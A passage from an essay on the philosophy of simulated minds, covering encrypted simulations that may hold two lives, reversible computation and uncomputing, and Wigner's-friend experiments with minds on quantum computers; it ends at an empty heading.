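These gates would not be enough. Given 3 volts, a NOT gate that worked on both readings would need an output above 5 volts for the first reading and below 2.5 volts for the second, which is impossible. Three ranges can represent only three of the four pairs of bits, so the missing pair would need a fourth range with less tidy labels. The encrypted numbers represent all four pairs, which makes the case for two independent minds stronger.

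### When a second life can survive secure encryption

Cryptographers put several messages into one ciphertext because encrypted calculation is slow. This is called packing, and each message has its own "slot". *Fully Homomorphic SIMD Operations* (Smart and Vercauteren, 2011) shows how a single operation on ciphertexts can act on many hidden values at once, and applies this to searching an encrypted database. Halevi and Shoup's *Algorithms in HElib* describes HElib, a software library that focuses on using packing effectively.

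In *Batch Fully Homomorphic Encryption over the Integers*, Cheon, Coron and colleagues (2013) add packing to the whole-number scheme. They replace the one secret prime with many and use the Chinese remainder theorem to give each ciphertext one slot per prime, each holding a chosen bit with its own noise. In a test on a desktop computer, they homomorphically ran 531 encryptions of AES, a standard cipher, in parallel, averaging about 12 minutes each. If each slot had held a simulated brain instead of a message, a functionalist would have had to consider whether the run contained 531 minds.

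An encrypted run is much less likely to contain a second life by accident. The simplified scheme does have one unplanned reading, because adding and multiplying also follow regular rules for odd and even numbers, which makes 2 a third key. Decrypting 15, 10, 6 and 16 with it gives 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the computer is running the program on those bits too. But the program produces a mind only if its starting bits describe one.

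Wrong keys almost always give noise, because there are far fewer short keys than possible starting states. This is true even if a great many starting states describe a working mind. If 2⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ of the possible million-bit starting states did, trying every key of up to 1,000 bits on random-looking data would still have less than 1 chance in 2⁴⁹⁸⁰⁰⁰ of finding one.

Some steps in secure schemes also destroy unplanned readings during the run. To keep ciphertexts from growing, Cheon and colleagues divide each result by a public number and keep the remainder. This number is a multiple of all the secret primes, so every planned bit survives. In the small example, the public number could be 15. The product 15 × 15 = 225 is odd, but its remainder on division by 15 is 0, which is even, so the reading under key 2 fails. The readings under keys 3 and 5 remain correct.

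Refreshing the noise is a bigger obstacle, because it relies on the encrypted copy of the key. Under an unrelated second key, that copy would decrypt to a meaningless string of bits. The computer would in effect be decrypting the second life with the wrong key, and the first refresh would turn it into gibberish. This undermines one step in Wegloop and Vach's argument, which requires the encrypted program to be the same for every key. In a secure scheme with refreshing, the program relies on published data made from a particular secret key.

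A secure run can hold two lives, but only if one person sets up both, which removes the obstacle. Cheon and colleagues' scheme refreshes every slot in parallel, with about as much work as the original scheme needs to refresh one bit. Its secret primes together form a single secret key, and the published data include what is needed to refresh each slot.

### The box of sand

Wegloop and Vach anticipate the reply that one run can produce two experiences. The reply relies on what they call assumption Φ (phi), that a computation creates every experience it can be interpreted as simulating. They accept that Φ removes the contradiction, but object that almost any physical process can be interpreted as simulating a person, so Φ absurdly implies that almost any physical process creates a person's experiences.

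Wegloop and Vach's example is a shaken box of sand. You choose some yes-or-no facts about the grains, such as one binary digit of a grain's position, and list them in an order that spells out the question video. You then shake the box and hope that the same facts, in the same order, spell out the person's answer. For any particular choice of facts, the chance of getting an answer of only 100 bits is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰. But there are about 9 × 10⁵⁸ ways to choose 100 facts out of 200, so after a thorough shake some choice will almost certainly work. Wegloop and Vach calculate that the wait for a match shrinks towards zero as the files get longer. That is too optimistic, because the shake has to change at least one fact for each bit that differs between the question and the answer, but a longer shake can do this.

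They conclude that under Φ the sand and any computer would have a great many experiences. This comes close to what they call hyper-panpsychism, the view that every physical process produces every possible experience. If that were true, nobody could create one particular experience on purpose.

The sand only matches one input to one output. If the video had shown a cat, the chosen grains would not have tended to spell out a reaction to a cat. Nothing in the box corresponds to the steps between question and answer, and you can choose the right grains only after looking up the answer. Wegloop and Vach point out that deterministic laws govern the grains, so the process that leads from question to answer isn't random. But deterministic laws also govern the rock during its four minutes, and they aren't enough to make the rock or the sand run a program.

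The encrypted run differs from the sand because changing a bit of either video changes the corresponding output as the program requires, while the keys stay the same. A functionalist can therefore replace Φ with a stricter principle, that a process creates the experiences belonging to every computation it actually carries out. This principle implies two experiences in the encrypted run and none in the sand. It requires a good account of what it takes to carry out a computation, but functionalists need one anyway. The technicians could still simulate the experience they chose, but they would also create others they might not know about.

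The possibility that one run contains two minds changes a moral conclusion of the paper. Wegloop and Vach suggest that a simulation that seems to suffer and one that seems happy might be ethically equivalent, since neither would feel what it appears to feel. They add that it may still be best to treat simulations as if they did. If the run really contains two minds, an operator with one key could watch a woman enjoy an afternoon by the sea while another woman in the same run was in pain.

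### Machines, runs and computations

The number of minds in these cases depends on what we count. The table assumes that the right computation is enough for a mind.

| Case | Machines | Runs | Mind-producing computations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plain simulation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two different simulations taking turns on a computer | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| The ambiguous run with two lives | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| One brain whose neurons fill many slots | 1 | 1 | 1 |
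| The box of sand | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A functionalist should count computations rather than machines or runs. Counting by machine gives the wrong answer when two simulations take turns on one machine, and it is also problematic if several machines share the work of running one mind. Counting by run brings back the contradiction, because the ambiguous run would have to contain a single mind that is both being asked its name and watching a cat.

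Shagrir takes the possibility of several minds in one system as a reason to doubt that computation is enough for a mind. He objects that the extra minds would be deluded about the world and have no effect on it. This fairly describes many of the minds one could read into a set of gates, but not the two people on the video calls, who both see a real video and give answers that a caller can decrypt.

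*Can a Brain Possess Two Minds?* (2012), also by Shagrir, argues that the result undermines the assumption that the mental supervenes on the physical. But in the ambiguous run there is still no mental difference without a physical one, because the list of numbers and the program fix both lives, and changing either life requires changing a number. We have to give up the stronger idea that each physical process fixes just one mind.

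Requiring a computation to be connected to the world in the right way, for example through a camera and a screen, might exclude the second mind. Shagrir replies that anyone who adds this requirement gives up the claim that computation alone is enough for a mind. The requirement also doesn't exclude either mind in the two-call case, because both computations have such connections.

We can't count the lives by counting keys or slots either. Packing usually speeds up one large computation, so a single ciphertext might hold a thousand neurons of the same brain. Each slot would then contain a fragment of one life, and the computer would regularly move data between slots, which Cheon and colleagues can do during a refresh without extra computation. Two lives remain separate computations as long as no data passes between them. If the technicians let sound pass from one woman's slots to the other's,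 the two could talk like people in a room. If they connected the two brains as densely as the halves of one brain, it would be hard to argue that there were still two women, and there may be no exact point at which two minds became one.

Counting computations also raises a problem when the two lives are identical. Suppose the technicians encrypt the same afternoon under both keys, so that the list contains only 15s and 16s. Both keys then reveal an identical woman on an identical beach. If a computation is an abstract pattern, the run carries out only one. But an engineer could still add 10 to one of the 15s and change what happens under key 3 without affecting the afternoon under key 5. That suggests there were two women all along, even though their lives were identical until the engineer interfered.

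## The simulation that is run forward and then backward

The reversed simulation may also contain two identical lives, but one follows the other, and the second runs backward. Suppose the computer simulates the woman's hour of pain from noon to one o'clock and undoes it from one to two. Its memory at 1:30 then matches its memory at 12:30, and its memory at two o'clock matches its memory at noon. Whether she suffers after one o'clock depends on what the computer does when it undoes a step.

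### Why most computers can't go backward

An ordinary computer can't undo its steps, because it keeps losing information. The operation AND gives 0 for three different pairs of bits (00, 01 and 10), so someone who sees only the 0 can't tell which pair produced it. Resetting a bit to 0 also loses its old value.

This loss produces heat. The mathematician John von Neumann reputedly thought that every elementary operation had to give off heat. Around 1960 the physicist Rolf Landauer concluded that only operations that lose information have to. *Time, Space, and Energy in Reversible Computing* (Vitányi, 2005) explains that erasing one bit gives off at least kT ln 2 of energy, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Computers in 2005 gave off about 3,000 times as much per operation.

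A reversible computer never merges two states into one, so each state has at most one predecessor (Buhrman, Tromp and Vitányi, *Time and Space Bounds for Reversible Simulation*). Engineers can build such a computer from Toffoli gates, which take three bits and flip the third if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it becomes the AND of the other two.

| Before | After one use | After a second use |
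|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 | 000 |
| 010 | 010 | 010 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 110 | 111 | 110 |

A Toffoli gate keeps its inputs alongside the answer, so no information is lost, and applying the gate again restores the original bits. With enough extra bits, Toffoli gates can run any program, and applying the same gates in reverse order undoes it.

### Computing, copying and uncomputing

A reversible program can't discard information, so its memory soon fills with intermediate results. In 1973, Charles Bennett found a way to clear them. (Vitányi notes that Yves Lecerf had published a similar method ten years earlier, which hardly anyone noticed.) The computer runs the program and records each step on a "history tape". It copies the answer into blank memory, then runs backward, using the tape to undo each step and clearing the tape as it goes. At the end, it holds only the input and the answer.

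Bennett's method takes only a few times as long as the original program, but the tape grows with every step, so an hour of brain activity needs sixty times as much tape as a minute. He later found a method that uses far less memory by saving occasional checkpoints. To simulate the hour, the computer calculates the state at the midpoint, uses it to calculate the state at the end, and then repeats the first half to cancel the saved midpoint. It handles each half the same way, splitting it in two, and so on.

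With the hour divided into eight stretches, this takes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 runs of one stretch each. The first stretch runs eight times and the last only once. In every run, the computer calculates the stretch, uses the result to save or cancel a checkpoint, and undoes its working. With 1,024 stretches, it would need only 11 checkpoints but 59,049 runs. Any reversible computer that simulated a brain in this way would compute and undo the same minutes repeatedly, so the backward half of a computation isn't peculiar to the thought experiment. Anyone who wanted to know how much the woman suffered would have to decide whether to count the undoing.

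A reversible program can run on hardware that isn't reversible. Vitányi points out that a computer running such a program can still give off heat, and with present technology it would. The machine would restore its memory by two o'clock, but the heat would leave traces of the hour in the room. For the woman's pain to leave no trace, the hardware would have to be physically reversible too, like the idealized computer physicists describe that is made of colliding billiard balls.

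### Four things people call reversal

Uncomputing is easy to confuse with three other procedures. A technician could store every state of the woman's brain and play the recording backward. He could also simulate a brain in a world where every particle retraces its path. Or he could restore a backup. Aaronson mentions restoring from backup and uncomputing together as ways to take back what someone has done to a simulation. But uncomputing reverses the simulation step by step, while restoring a backup replaces its current state with a saved one.

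| Procedure | What the computer does | Effect of changing a bit partway through |
|---|---|---|
| Uncomputing | Applies the inverse of each step, beginning with the last | Later states change as the inverse steps require |
| Playing a recording backward | Shows the stored states from last to first | The other stored states stay the same |
| Simulating reversed physics | Calculates a world in which the particles retrace their paths | Later states change, and the brain soon stops retracing its past |
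| Restoring a backup | Overwrites the memory with an earlier state | The backup overwrites the change |

Unlike a recording played in either direction, a machine that is uncomputing still has counterfactual structure, though it is that of the inverse program. If an engineer replaced the whole memory at 1:20 with the memory from a different hour, the machine would undo that hour instead.

The simulation of reversed physics does not need a reversible computer. It calculates each state from the one before, but in the simulated world light travels from the woman's eyes to the lamp. The laws of physics still determine what would happen if something were different. However, the brain's backward behaviour is fragile. In *Does a Computer have an Arrow of Time?*, Maroney (2007) notes that a world in which entropy (roughly, disorder) decreases must start with its microscopic parts highly correlated.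 Moving a few molecules would break some of these correlations, and the brain would stop running backward.

Restoring a backup takes the computer straight from its state at one o'clock to its state at noon, without passing through the states between. The computer would reach the same noon state whatever had happened during the hour, so restoring the backup is an erasure in Landauer's sense. The hour before the restoration was an ordinary simulation with ordinary counterfactual structure. Only uncomputing the run, which takes the computer back through the intermediate states, raises the question of whether there is a second hour of experience.

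### What the backward half computes

Maroney shows why reversing an ordinary computation usually doesn't produce another ordinary computation. Resetting a bit takes both 0 and 1 to 0. In reverse, a 0 sometimes stays 0 and sometimes becomes 1, and the bit's starting value doesn't determine which. Maroney calls this operation "unset from zero". If a computer built from ordinary operations were reversed, it would perform unpredictable ones and would no longer be a general-purpose computer.

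The history tape makes the backward run predictable, but that run still isn't a brain simulation. Suppose the woman has seen a doctor in a red tie, and at 12:30 she forgets its colour. If she had remembered a blue tie, forgetting its colour would have left her brain in the same state. At 1:30 the computer undoes the forgetting, and her brain regains the memory of red. The information that the tie was red, not blue, comes only from the history tape, which isn't part of her brain. The forward half of the simulation follows the brain's own rule, but the backward half follows a different rule that needs information from outside the brain.

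If the technicians simulated the brain and its surroundings molecule by molecule, under reversible laws, they wouldn't need the tape. The missing information would come from slight movements of the simulated air and tissue, which still don't work as a memory in the ordinary sense.

Maroney argues that computation doesn't have to go in the direction of increasing entropy. Lawrence Schulman and Stephen Hawking had argued that it does, since recording or erasing information gives off heat. Maroney replies that Landauer's result is a theorem that assumes entropy is increasing. If entropy were decreasing, the same derivation would set a maximum on the heat instead of a minimum, and a computer could still perform the usual operations in the usual order. He concludes that if our sense of time depends on computation alone, it needn't follow entropy. A computational functionalist holds that it does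 depend on computation alone, and so has to look for the direction of felt time in the computation itself.

### The same states again

The simplest reason to think the woman suffers again in the second hour is that the same states occur. At 1:01, the part of the memory that represents her brain is in the same state as at 12:59. The control circuits differ, but perhaps only by the one bit that sets whether the machine runs forward or backward. If a brain state is enough for the feeling that goes with it, she is in pain at 1:01, and the second hour is as bad as the first.

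Suppose the doctor says her name just before one o'clock, taking half a second. After the turn, the states in which she hears the end of her name come before those in which she hears the beginning. If only the states matter, as this answer assumes, their order makes no difference to what she hears. But then it is hard to see why a computer has to connect the states at all, which is how the man in Egan's novel arrives at the dust theory. A recording would also be enough, since it contains every state. A functionalist who denies that recordings are conscious therefore needs another reason to count the second hour as conscious.

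### The same hour in the same felt order

Memory may give the woman's experience a direction. She hears a dog bark in the simulation at 12:20 and remembers it at 12:40. After the simulation reverses at 1:00, her brain contains the same memory at 1:20, but the states in which she hears the bark don't recur until 1:40. If her felt past is whatever her brain has memories of, the bark is in her past at both 12:40 and 1:20. On this view, she experiences the second hour in the usual order, from the beginning toward the reversal, even though the simulation runs through those states in the opposite order.

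Hemmo and Shenker (2019), in *The Second Law of Thermodynamics and the Psychological Arrow of Time*, give this idea some support. They argue that our sense of a direction in time must come from an asymmetry in the parts of the brain that produce the experience. Ideally, someone could then examine a brain at a single instant and tell which direction in time it experiences as the past. They would reach the same answer for the woman's brain at 12:59 and at 1:01. Hemmo and Shenker might not apply their condition to her, since they presume that neither a pendulum clock nor a physical Turing machine experiences anything. Someone who believes in simulated minds can still apply it.

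The idea is older than computers. In the 1890s, Ludwig Boltzmann suggested that if some region of the universe were becoming more orderly, creatures living there would take the opposite direction of time to be the future, just as people call the direction towards the centre of the earth "down". Futility Closet's *A New Perspective* (2021) quotes a related case from a 1951 essay by the philosopher Donald Williams. He imagined a human life lying crosswise in time, with its birth in the east, its death in the west and its stream of consciousness running alongside a garden path. In the same essay, Williams supposed that if every movement in a man's body were reversed, the man would experience his life in the usual order and see everyone around him going from the grave to the cradle.

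This answer has an odd consequence for the woman at one o'clock. At 12:59 she expects another minute of pain, and it comes. At 1:01 she has the same memories and expects the same minute. In her felt order that minute also comes, but by the clock it has already passed. So two streams of experience lead up to the turn, one from each side, and neither continues beyond it. She can't notice the turn, because noticing it would require a later state with a memory of it. Even if the technicians promised her at 12:59 that the machine was about to take her pain away, she would never feel relief.

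If they stopped the machine halfway, at 1:30, the second stream would cover only the last half hour before the turn. In the order she feels it, the stream would begin with her already remembering half an hour of pain that it doesn't contain. The memory would still be accurate, because she went through that half hour the first time.

### Whether a reversed brain has a mind

Tim Maudlin, who invented Olympia, rejected this way of thinking in *Remarks on the Passing of Time* (2002). He holds that time really passes from past to future. One objection is that a person's exact reverse would have the same experiences and be just as sure that time passed the other way. Maudlin sees no reason to think that the reversed person would have any experiences, because a reversed brain doesn't work like a normal one. The reversed person's eyes emit light instead of absorbing it, and signals travel up the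 nerve fibres toward the cell bodies that normally send them. Since the two brains differ physically, someone who accepts supervenience can consistently say that only one of them has a mind.

Huw Price would deny that the brains differ in the way Maudlin supposes. In *Time's Arrow and Eddington's Challenge*, Price (2010) treats the choice of which direction of time to call the future as a convention. Any physical process that seemed to show the real direction could itself be pointing forward or backward, and no further physical fact could settle which. If you call two o'clock the beginning and one o'clock the end, the nerve signals in the woman's second hour travel in the normal direction. On Price's view, it would be arbitrary to give a mind to one half of the run and deny it to the other because of how we label the directions of time.

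Mazzola finds Maudlin's reply to Price's argument inadequate and thinks there is a more effective one. But we don't have to settle whether time itself has a direction, because the computer is in a room with a clock and an engineer, and both halves of the run have to take place during the same afternoon.

### The hour that forms no memories

If the engineer removes the dog's bark at 12:20, the woman has no memory of a bark at 12:40, because the bark caused the memory. In the second hour, removing the states of hearing the bark at 1:40 doesn't affect the memory at 1:20, which is already over, but removing the memory at 1:20 may change the states at 1:40. In the backward half, the state that looks like a memory of the bark helps to produce the state that looks like hearing it.

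This supports the view that the woman experiences only the first hour. Forming a memory means that an event leaves a trace, and making a decision means that reasons lead to a choice. In the backward half, the traces come before the events and the choices come before the reasons. According to Maroney, any system that gathers information and acts on it starts with an internal state unconnected to some fact about its surroundings, and interacts with them until the two match. The reversed system starts with the two matching and interacts with its surroundings until they no longer match. Maroney finds that both kinds of interaction can increase entropy equally, so the woman's two hours differ in the direction of cause and effect, not in the production of heat.

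On this view, a thought that began just before the simulation reverses at one o'clock stays unfinished, as it would if the power failed. The machine's memory has the same contents at 12:59 and 1:01, but she is conscious only at 12:59. The two moments also differ physically, because the machine is doing different things, just as a ball on its way up differs from one on its way down even if a photograph shows them in the same place.

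Price could reply that the direction comes from the engineer. She can change what comes later by the clock but not what came earlier, because she lives in a world where entropy increases. In a universe that contained only the machine, nothing would mark one half as the original. This is a serious reply to anyone who thinks experience must depend only on what happens inside the machine, but it has less force against a functionalist who uses the counterfactual test, which already relies on a difference between earlier states and the later ones they lead to. By that test, the first hour runs the woman's brain and the second runs an inverse program with a different rule.

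The second hour may still contain some kind of experience, since functionalism doesn't rule out that a different computation could produce one. The inverse program is as complicated as the original and responds just as precisely to changes. If it does have an experience, we have no reason to expect this to be pain, the opposite of pain, or anything we have a word for. The usual argument for the woman's suffering is that the machine does what her brain would do, and a functionalist can say only that this argument doesn't cover the hour from one to two.

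### A round trip that counts as nothing

Aaronson's last option was that nobody experiences anything in either half. It appeals to people who judge a computation only by its inputs and outputs, which here match those of an idle machine.

This answer has a problem. Suppose the technicians will toss a coin at one o'clock to decide whether to reverse the simulation. If it lands tails, they leave the woman as she is, and she has suffered for an hour. If it lands heads, they start the reversal, and by two o'clock she will never have suffered. At 12:59 the machine is doing the same thing either way, so either there is no fact yet about whether she is in pain, or the fact depends on a coin toss that hasn't happened.

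Aaronson accepts a similar consequence of his own proposal that consciousness requires irreversible effects. He admits that one might have to look billions of years ahead to find out whether an effect was irreversible. He doesn't think this is as bad as it sounds, since consciousness presumably plays no causal role in the fundamental laws of physics. If so, the future wouldn't be acting on the past. But whether the woman is in pain still matters at 12:59, when somebody could stop the machine, and on this view they couldn't tell whether she was, even if they knew everything about the machine up to that moment.

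The argument from inputs and outputs also proves too much. A hiker who walks a ten-mile loop ends up where she started, but she has still walked ten miles. Denying this means ignoring everything between the beginning and the end, and a functionalist who does that can't distinguish the woman's brain from the giant table of responses.

### The mathematician whose proof remains

In a variant, the technicians simulate a mathematician in a room with pencil and paper, and by one o'clock he has proved a theorem that nobody had been able to prove. They copy the text of the proof into a blank part of the memory, outside the simulation, and then undo everything else. By two o'clock he is back in his noon state, before he picked up the pencil, but the copy of the proof remains. This applies Bennett's method of computing, copying and uncomputing to a simulated person.

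The copying step is reversible. The computer adds each bit of the proof to a 0, ignoring the carry, which leaves the original text unchanged. But the procedure as a whole now does something, even if a run is judged only by its net effect, because it started with an empty space in memory and ended with a proof.

That person might now say that the mathematician was conscious after all, because a result survived. But the technicians copied the proof at one o'clock, after his hour of work was over, and they could have copied just a single bit recording whether he had succeeded. It is hard to believe that an hour of experience depends on whether somebody saves one bit afterward. Counting only the thoughts that contributed to the result would not help either, because the minute he spent worrying about his daughter at 12:15 was as much a part of his hour as the algebra, even though it did not affect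 the proof.

The technicians could also erase the stored proof. If nobody has read it, they can run the same hour again, add the new proof to the stored copy, which turns every bit back to 0, and then reverse the second run too. Someone who counts only net effects would then have to say that the mathematician had done the work on Monday, when the copy existed, but had never done it once the copy was erased by Tuesday.

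It is more natural to say that he did the work between noon and one. Taylor's principle that you can't get something from nothing supports this, since the proof had to come from somewhere and the forward run contains every step of finding it. But the technicians would have had the same proof if they had stopped the simulation at one o'clock, just after copying the text. The second hour only clears the memory, so the proof is no evidence that anyone experiences that hour.

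If the technicians let the simulation continue from its restored noon state and showed him the proof, he would sincerely say he had never seen it. That would be poor evidence that he wasn't conscious when he wrote it. Patients under some sedatives talk with their doctors and remember nothing of it afterwards, but we don't conclude that they were unconscious during the conversation.

We also can't tell from the proof how many times he did the thinking. If the computer used Bennett's checkpoint method with eight stretches, it would need 27 runs to reach the end of the hour and, after copying the proof, another 27 to clear the final state. It would have calculated his first seven and a half minutes sixteen times and undone them sixteen times, and the text would be the same as if he had done the thinking once.

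## A quantum observer whose experience is undone, and a mind that is hardly run

The technicians who undo the mathematician's hour can't easily show that they have removed every trace of it, but they could check on a quantum computer. They would put a simulated mind through a suitable experiment, reverse the process, and take repeated measurements at the end to find out whether a trace survived anywhere.

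### Why interference shows that no record survives

A qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, can be in a superposition of 0 and 1. Each value then has an amplitude, a number that can be negative and whose square is the probability of measuring that value. An operation called the Hadamard gate turns a 0 into a superposition in which both amplitudes are 1/√2, so measuring the qubit gives each value half the time.

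If she applies the gate again before measuring, she always gets 0. The qubit can reach a final 1 by two routes. The route through an intermediate 0 has amplitude ½ and the route through an intermediate 1 has amplitude −½, so they cancel. The two routes to a final 0 each have amplitude ½, so they add up to an amplitude of 1. Physicists call this interference.

Suppose a stray photon picks up the qubit's value between the two gates. The two routes to a final 1 now end in different states of the world, one with a photon that carries a 0 and the other with a photon that carries a 1. Amplitudes cancel only if they belong to the same state, so the engineer finds 0 and 1 equally often, whether or not anyone looks at the photon. If she repeats the experiment many times and always finds 0, she can conclude that no record of the intermediate value survived.

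Decoherence is the spread of such records into the surroundings, and large warm objects are extremely hard to protect from it. According to the physicist Andrew Steane in *The extended Wigner's friend, many- and single-worlds and reasoning from observation*, moving one hydrogen atom by a nanometre on the far side of the Milky Way would change gravity here enough to disturb the motion of gas molecules within about ten nanoseconds. Nobody knows whether physics allows an interference experiment with a cat or a person. The proposals therefore use a mind that runs on a quantum computer, which engineers can shield and whose errors they can correct.

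### Deutsch's observer

In 1961, the physicist Eugene Wigner imagined a friend measuring a quantum system in a closed laboratory. If Wigner applies quantum theory to the whole laboratory, he must describe his friend as being in a superposition of having seen one result and having seen the other. As Wiseman, Cavalcanti and Rieffel (2022) recount in *A “thoughtful” Local Friendliness no-go theorem*, Wigner found this absurd and concluded that conscious beings must have a special role in quantum mechanics.

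In 1985 David Deutsch, one of the founders of quantum computing, proposed an experiment in which the friend is a mind on a quantum computer:

1. Engineers use a Hadamard gate to put a qubit into an equal superposition of 0 and 1.
2. The mind looks at the qubit. According to quantum theory, there is now a superposition of a mind that sees 0 and a mind that sees 1.
3. The mind writes a note outside its own memory, stating that it sees one definite value but not which.
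4. The engineers reverse step 2. The mind returns to its starting state and the qubit to its superposition, but the note remains.
5. The engineers apply the Hadamard gate again and measure the qubit.

If the mind's observation had left only one value in existence, the qubit would enter the last step as a plain 0 or a plain 1 and come out as 0 half the time. If both values still existed, it would always come out as 0. With only one value left, twenty runs in a row would all give 0 about once in a million tries.

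The note can survive because it has the same wording in both parts of the superposition.

| What the mind writes down | Does the note differ between the two parts? | Final measurement if quantum theory holds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | Always 0 |
| "I see one definite value" | No | Always 0 |
| "I see 0" or "I see 1" | Yes | 0 half the time |

The mathematician's technicians could copy out his whole proof, but Deutsch's engineers can keep only what both versions of the mind would have written, so nobody could ever learn which value the mind saw. If both versions existed, the question of which value it saw has no single answer, because there were two experiences and neither continued past the reversal.

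Deutsch thought that a long run of zeros would support the many-worlds interpretation. Steane agrees that single-world and many-worlds theories make different predictions, but doesn't think this experiment would decide between them. In the kind of single-world theory Steane defends, a definite outcome occurs only when a process leaves a permanent record. A quantum computer that engineers can fully reverse leaves no such record, so a defender of this theory also expects the zeros and denies that the machine observed anything.

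The note doesn't refute him, because a one-line program could print the same sentence without measuring the qubit. Steane also points out that the conclusions such a machine reaches depend on how people programmed or trained it. But if the machine simulates a human brain step by step, it produces the note in the same way that a person produces a report of what she sees. A functionalist who trusts the person's report needs a reason to discount the note. The later reversal doesn't seem to be one, since the mind wrote the note before engineers began to reverse it.

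### A theorem about other minds' thoughts

Wiseman and colleagues based a theorem on this kind of experiment. The friend, whom they call QUALL-E, is a human-level artificial intelligence running on a quantum computer. It plays Charlie, and two people play Alice and Bob. A source sends one particle of a linked pair to Charlie and the other to Bob, who is far away. Charlie measures his particle and sees either +1 or −1.

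Alice then chooses at random whether to ask Charlie what he saw and adopt his answer as her result, or to reverse his measurement, which erases his memory of it, and measure his particle herself. Bob chooses at random between two measurements on his particle. The theorem limits how often Alice's and Bob's results can be related as follows.

| | Bob makes measurement 1 | Bob makes measurement 2 |
|---|---|---|
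| Alice asks Charlie | Results should differ | Results should match |
| Alice reverses Charlie and measures | Results should differ | Results should differ |

Suppose Charlie saw +1, and that this is a fact whatever Alice does next. If she asks him what he saw, Bob needs −1 on measurement 1 and +1 on measurement 2. If she reverses him, Bob needs the opposite of her result, whichever measurement he makes. Bob's result can't depend on her choice, because no signal has had time to reach him. If she would find +1, a result of −1 on measurement 1 succeeds for both of her choices, but either result on measurement 2 succeeds for only one. If she would find −1, measurement 2 can succeed for both choices and measurement 1 for only one. Alice and Bob therefore succeed in at most three of the four cases, or 75 percent of the time, and the limit is the same if the results are partly random. Quantum theory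 predicts that they can reach about 85 percent.

The limit is the same as in John Bell's theorem, but Bell needed a further assumption, for example that the results of all the measurements are fixed in advance. Here it is enough that Charlie had one definite thought. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem*, a 2026 review, explains that the two theorems' limits differ when Alice and Bob each have three measurements to choose from, so that some results break Bell's limit but not this one.

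If an experiment with QUALL-E exceeded 75 percent, at least one of four philosophical assumptions would be false. The theorem also makes two technological assumptions, which must be true for the experiment to be possible. Wiseman and colleagues match each of the six assumptions to an approach to quantum theory that rejects it.

| Assumption | Roughly what it claims | Who gives it up | What giving it up costs |
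|---|---|---|---|
| Local Agency | A random choice is correlated only with relevant events that it could have influenced, at up to the speed of light | Hidden-variable theories, such as David Bohm's | Alice's choice goes together with events that are too far away or too early for it to affect |
| Physical Supervenience | Every thought depends on a physical process in a limited region of space and time | A version of many worlds in which each person's single mind follows one branch | Some working brains have no mind |
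| Ego Absolutism | My communicable thoughts are absolutely real | Relational and most many-worlds interpretations | I can't state without qualification what I am thinking |
| Friendliness | Anyone who displays at least my cognitive ability has thoughts, and those they communicate are as real as mine | Theories in which large objects spontaneously collapse into one state | A machine can equal me in conversation and still lack real thoughts |
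| Human-level AI | An ordinary digital computer can run a program as capable as a person | Roger Penrose | No program can match human understanding |
| Universal quantum computing | Engineers can build a quantum computer large and fast enough to run that program | Theories in which thinking causes collapse | Unknown physics disturbs the computer when it thinks |

*Beyond relationalism in quantum theory* (2023) explains that my thoughts are "absolutely real" in the sense that I don't have to describe them as relative to anyone or anything. *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) adds that Friendliness extends this status to Charlie's thoughts. Someone who believes in many worlds can accept that Charlie thinks and is conscious, but has to add that he saw +1 only relative to one branch.

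Alice's choice plays the same role as the coin the woman's technicians toss at one o'clock. Charlie has his thought before anyone decides whether to erase it. Saying that the thought was real only if Alice asked about it makes an earlier fact depend on a later random choice, which violates Local Agency. Saying that a fully reversible machine never has real thoughts avoids this but violates Friendliness. Steane's position is close to the second, since he reserves the word "observation" for outcomes that nobody can erase.

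People who accept simulated minds will find Friendliness hard to give up in Charlie's case. Under this assumption, the ability he displays is enough to credit him with thoughts, but a giant table of responses would display the same ability. A functionalist can therefore reject Friendliness for the table, but still has to accept that Charlie has thoughts if his program goes through the steps of a human brain. Giving up Local Agency or Physical Supervenience would also matter outside physics, because Taylor's argument that destroying a distant key can't end the encrypted woman's experience relies on similar principles.

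Kent (2023), in *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness*, thinks the theorem needs stronger assumptions because its current ones don't rule out different numbers of thinkers existing in different phases of the experiment. Kent believes this could happen even if there is only one world. The argument for the 75 percent limit depends on "what Charlie saw" being a single fact, so it fails if there were two Charlies who saw different things.

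Kent also questions Wiseman and colleagues' decision to speak of thoughts instead of consciousness. They did so to avoid disputes about what consciousness is, and because people may be unwilling to ascribe it to a machine. Kent replies that the reasons they give for their assumptions are convincing only if the thinker is conscious. If he is right, people would have to determine whether a reversible simulation has experiences before they could agree on what a score above 75 percent meant.

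### Experiments with simpler friends

Physicists have already exceeded the limit with friends that hardly anyone would call observers. Bong, Utreras-Alarcón and colleagues (2019) describe the first test of the original theorem in *A strong no-go theorem on the Wigner's friend paradox*. The friend in that test was the path of a single photon. They suggested tests with increasingly complex friends, up to AI agents in a quantum computer.

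Laux and Cavalcanti (2026), in *Extended Wigner's Friend Scenarios with Agent-like Observers on Quantum Computers*, took a step in this direction. They programmed three simple agents on an IBM quantum computer:

- A reflex agent records a measurement result and switches a two-state device on or off accordingly.
- A guessing agent uses one result to predict the next.
- A betting agent uses one result to decide how much to stake on the next.

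All of them scored above 75 percent. Because hardware is imperfect, a fair test also has to allow for runs in which Alice misreads the friend's record. If she misreads it 2 percent of the time, the limit rises to 76 percent.

Laux and Cavalcanti don't claim that such agents are equivalent to human observers. The experimenters work out the betting agent's policy beforehand, and the circuit carries it out without calculating the stakes itself. Laux and Cavalcanti expect quantum theory's predictions to be hard to doubt, but they think new physics could still appear as the friends become more sophisticated, which is a reason to keep testing. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* describes the full experiment as science fiction for the foreseeable future.

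There may also be limits on what such agents can do. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) sets out three minimal conditions for being an agent and argues that two of them conflict with the rule that nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. It concludes that the known ways around the rule are too limited for reliable agents. This is a problem for a mind that has to copy superpositions to think about them, but less clearly for a simulated human brain, whose program would mostly copy definite 0s and 1s, as the technicians did with the mathematician's proof.

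### Who had the experience?

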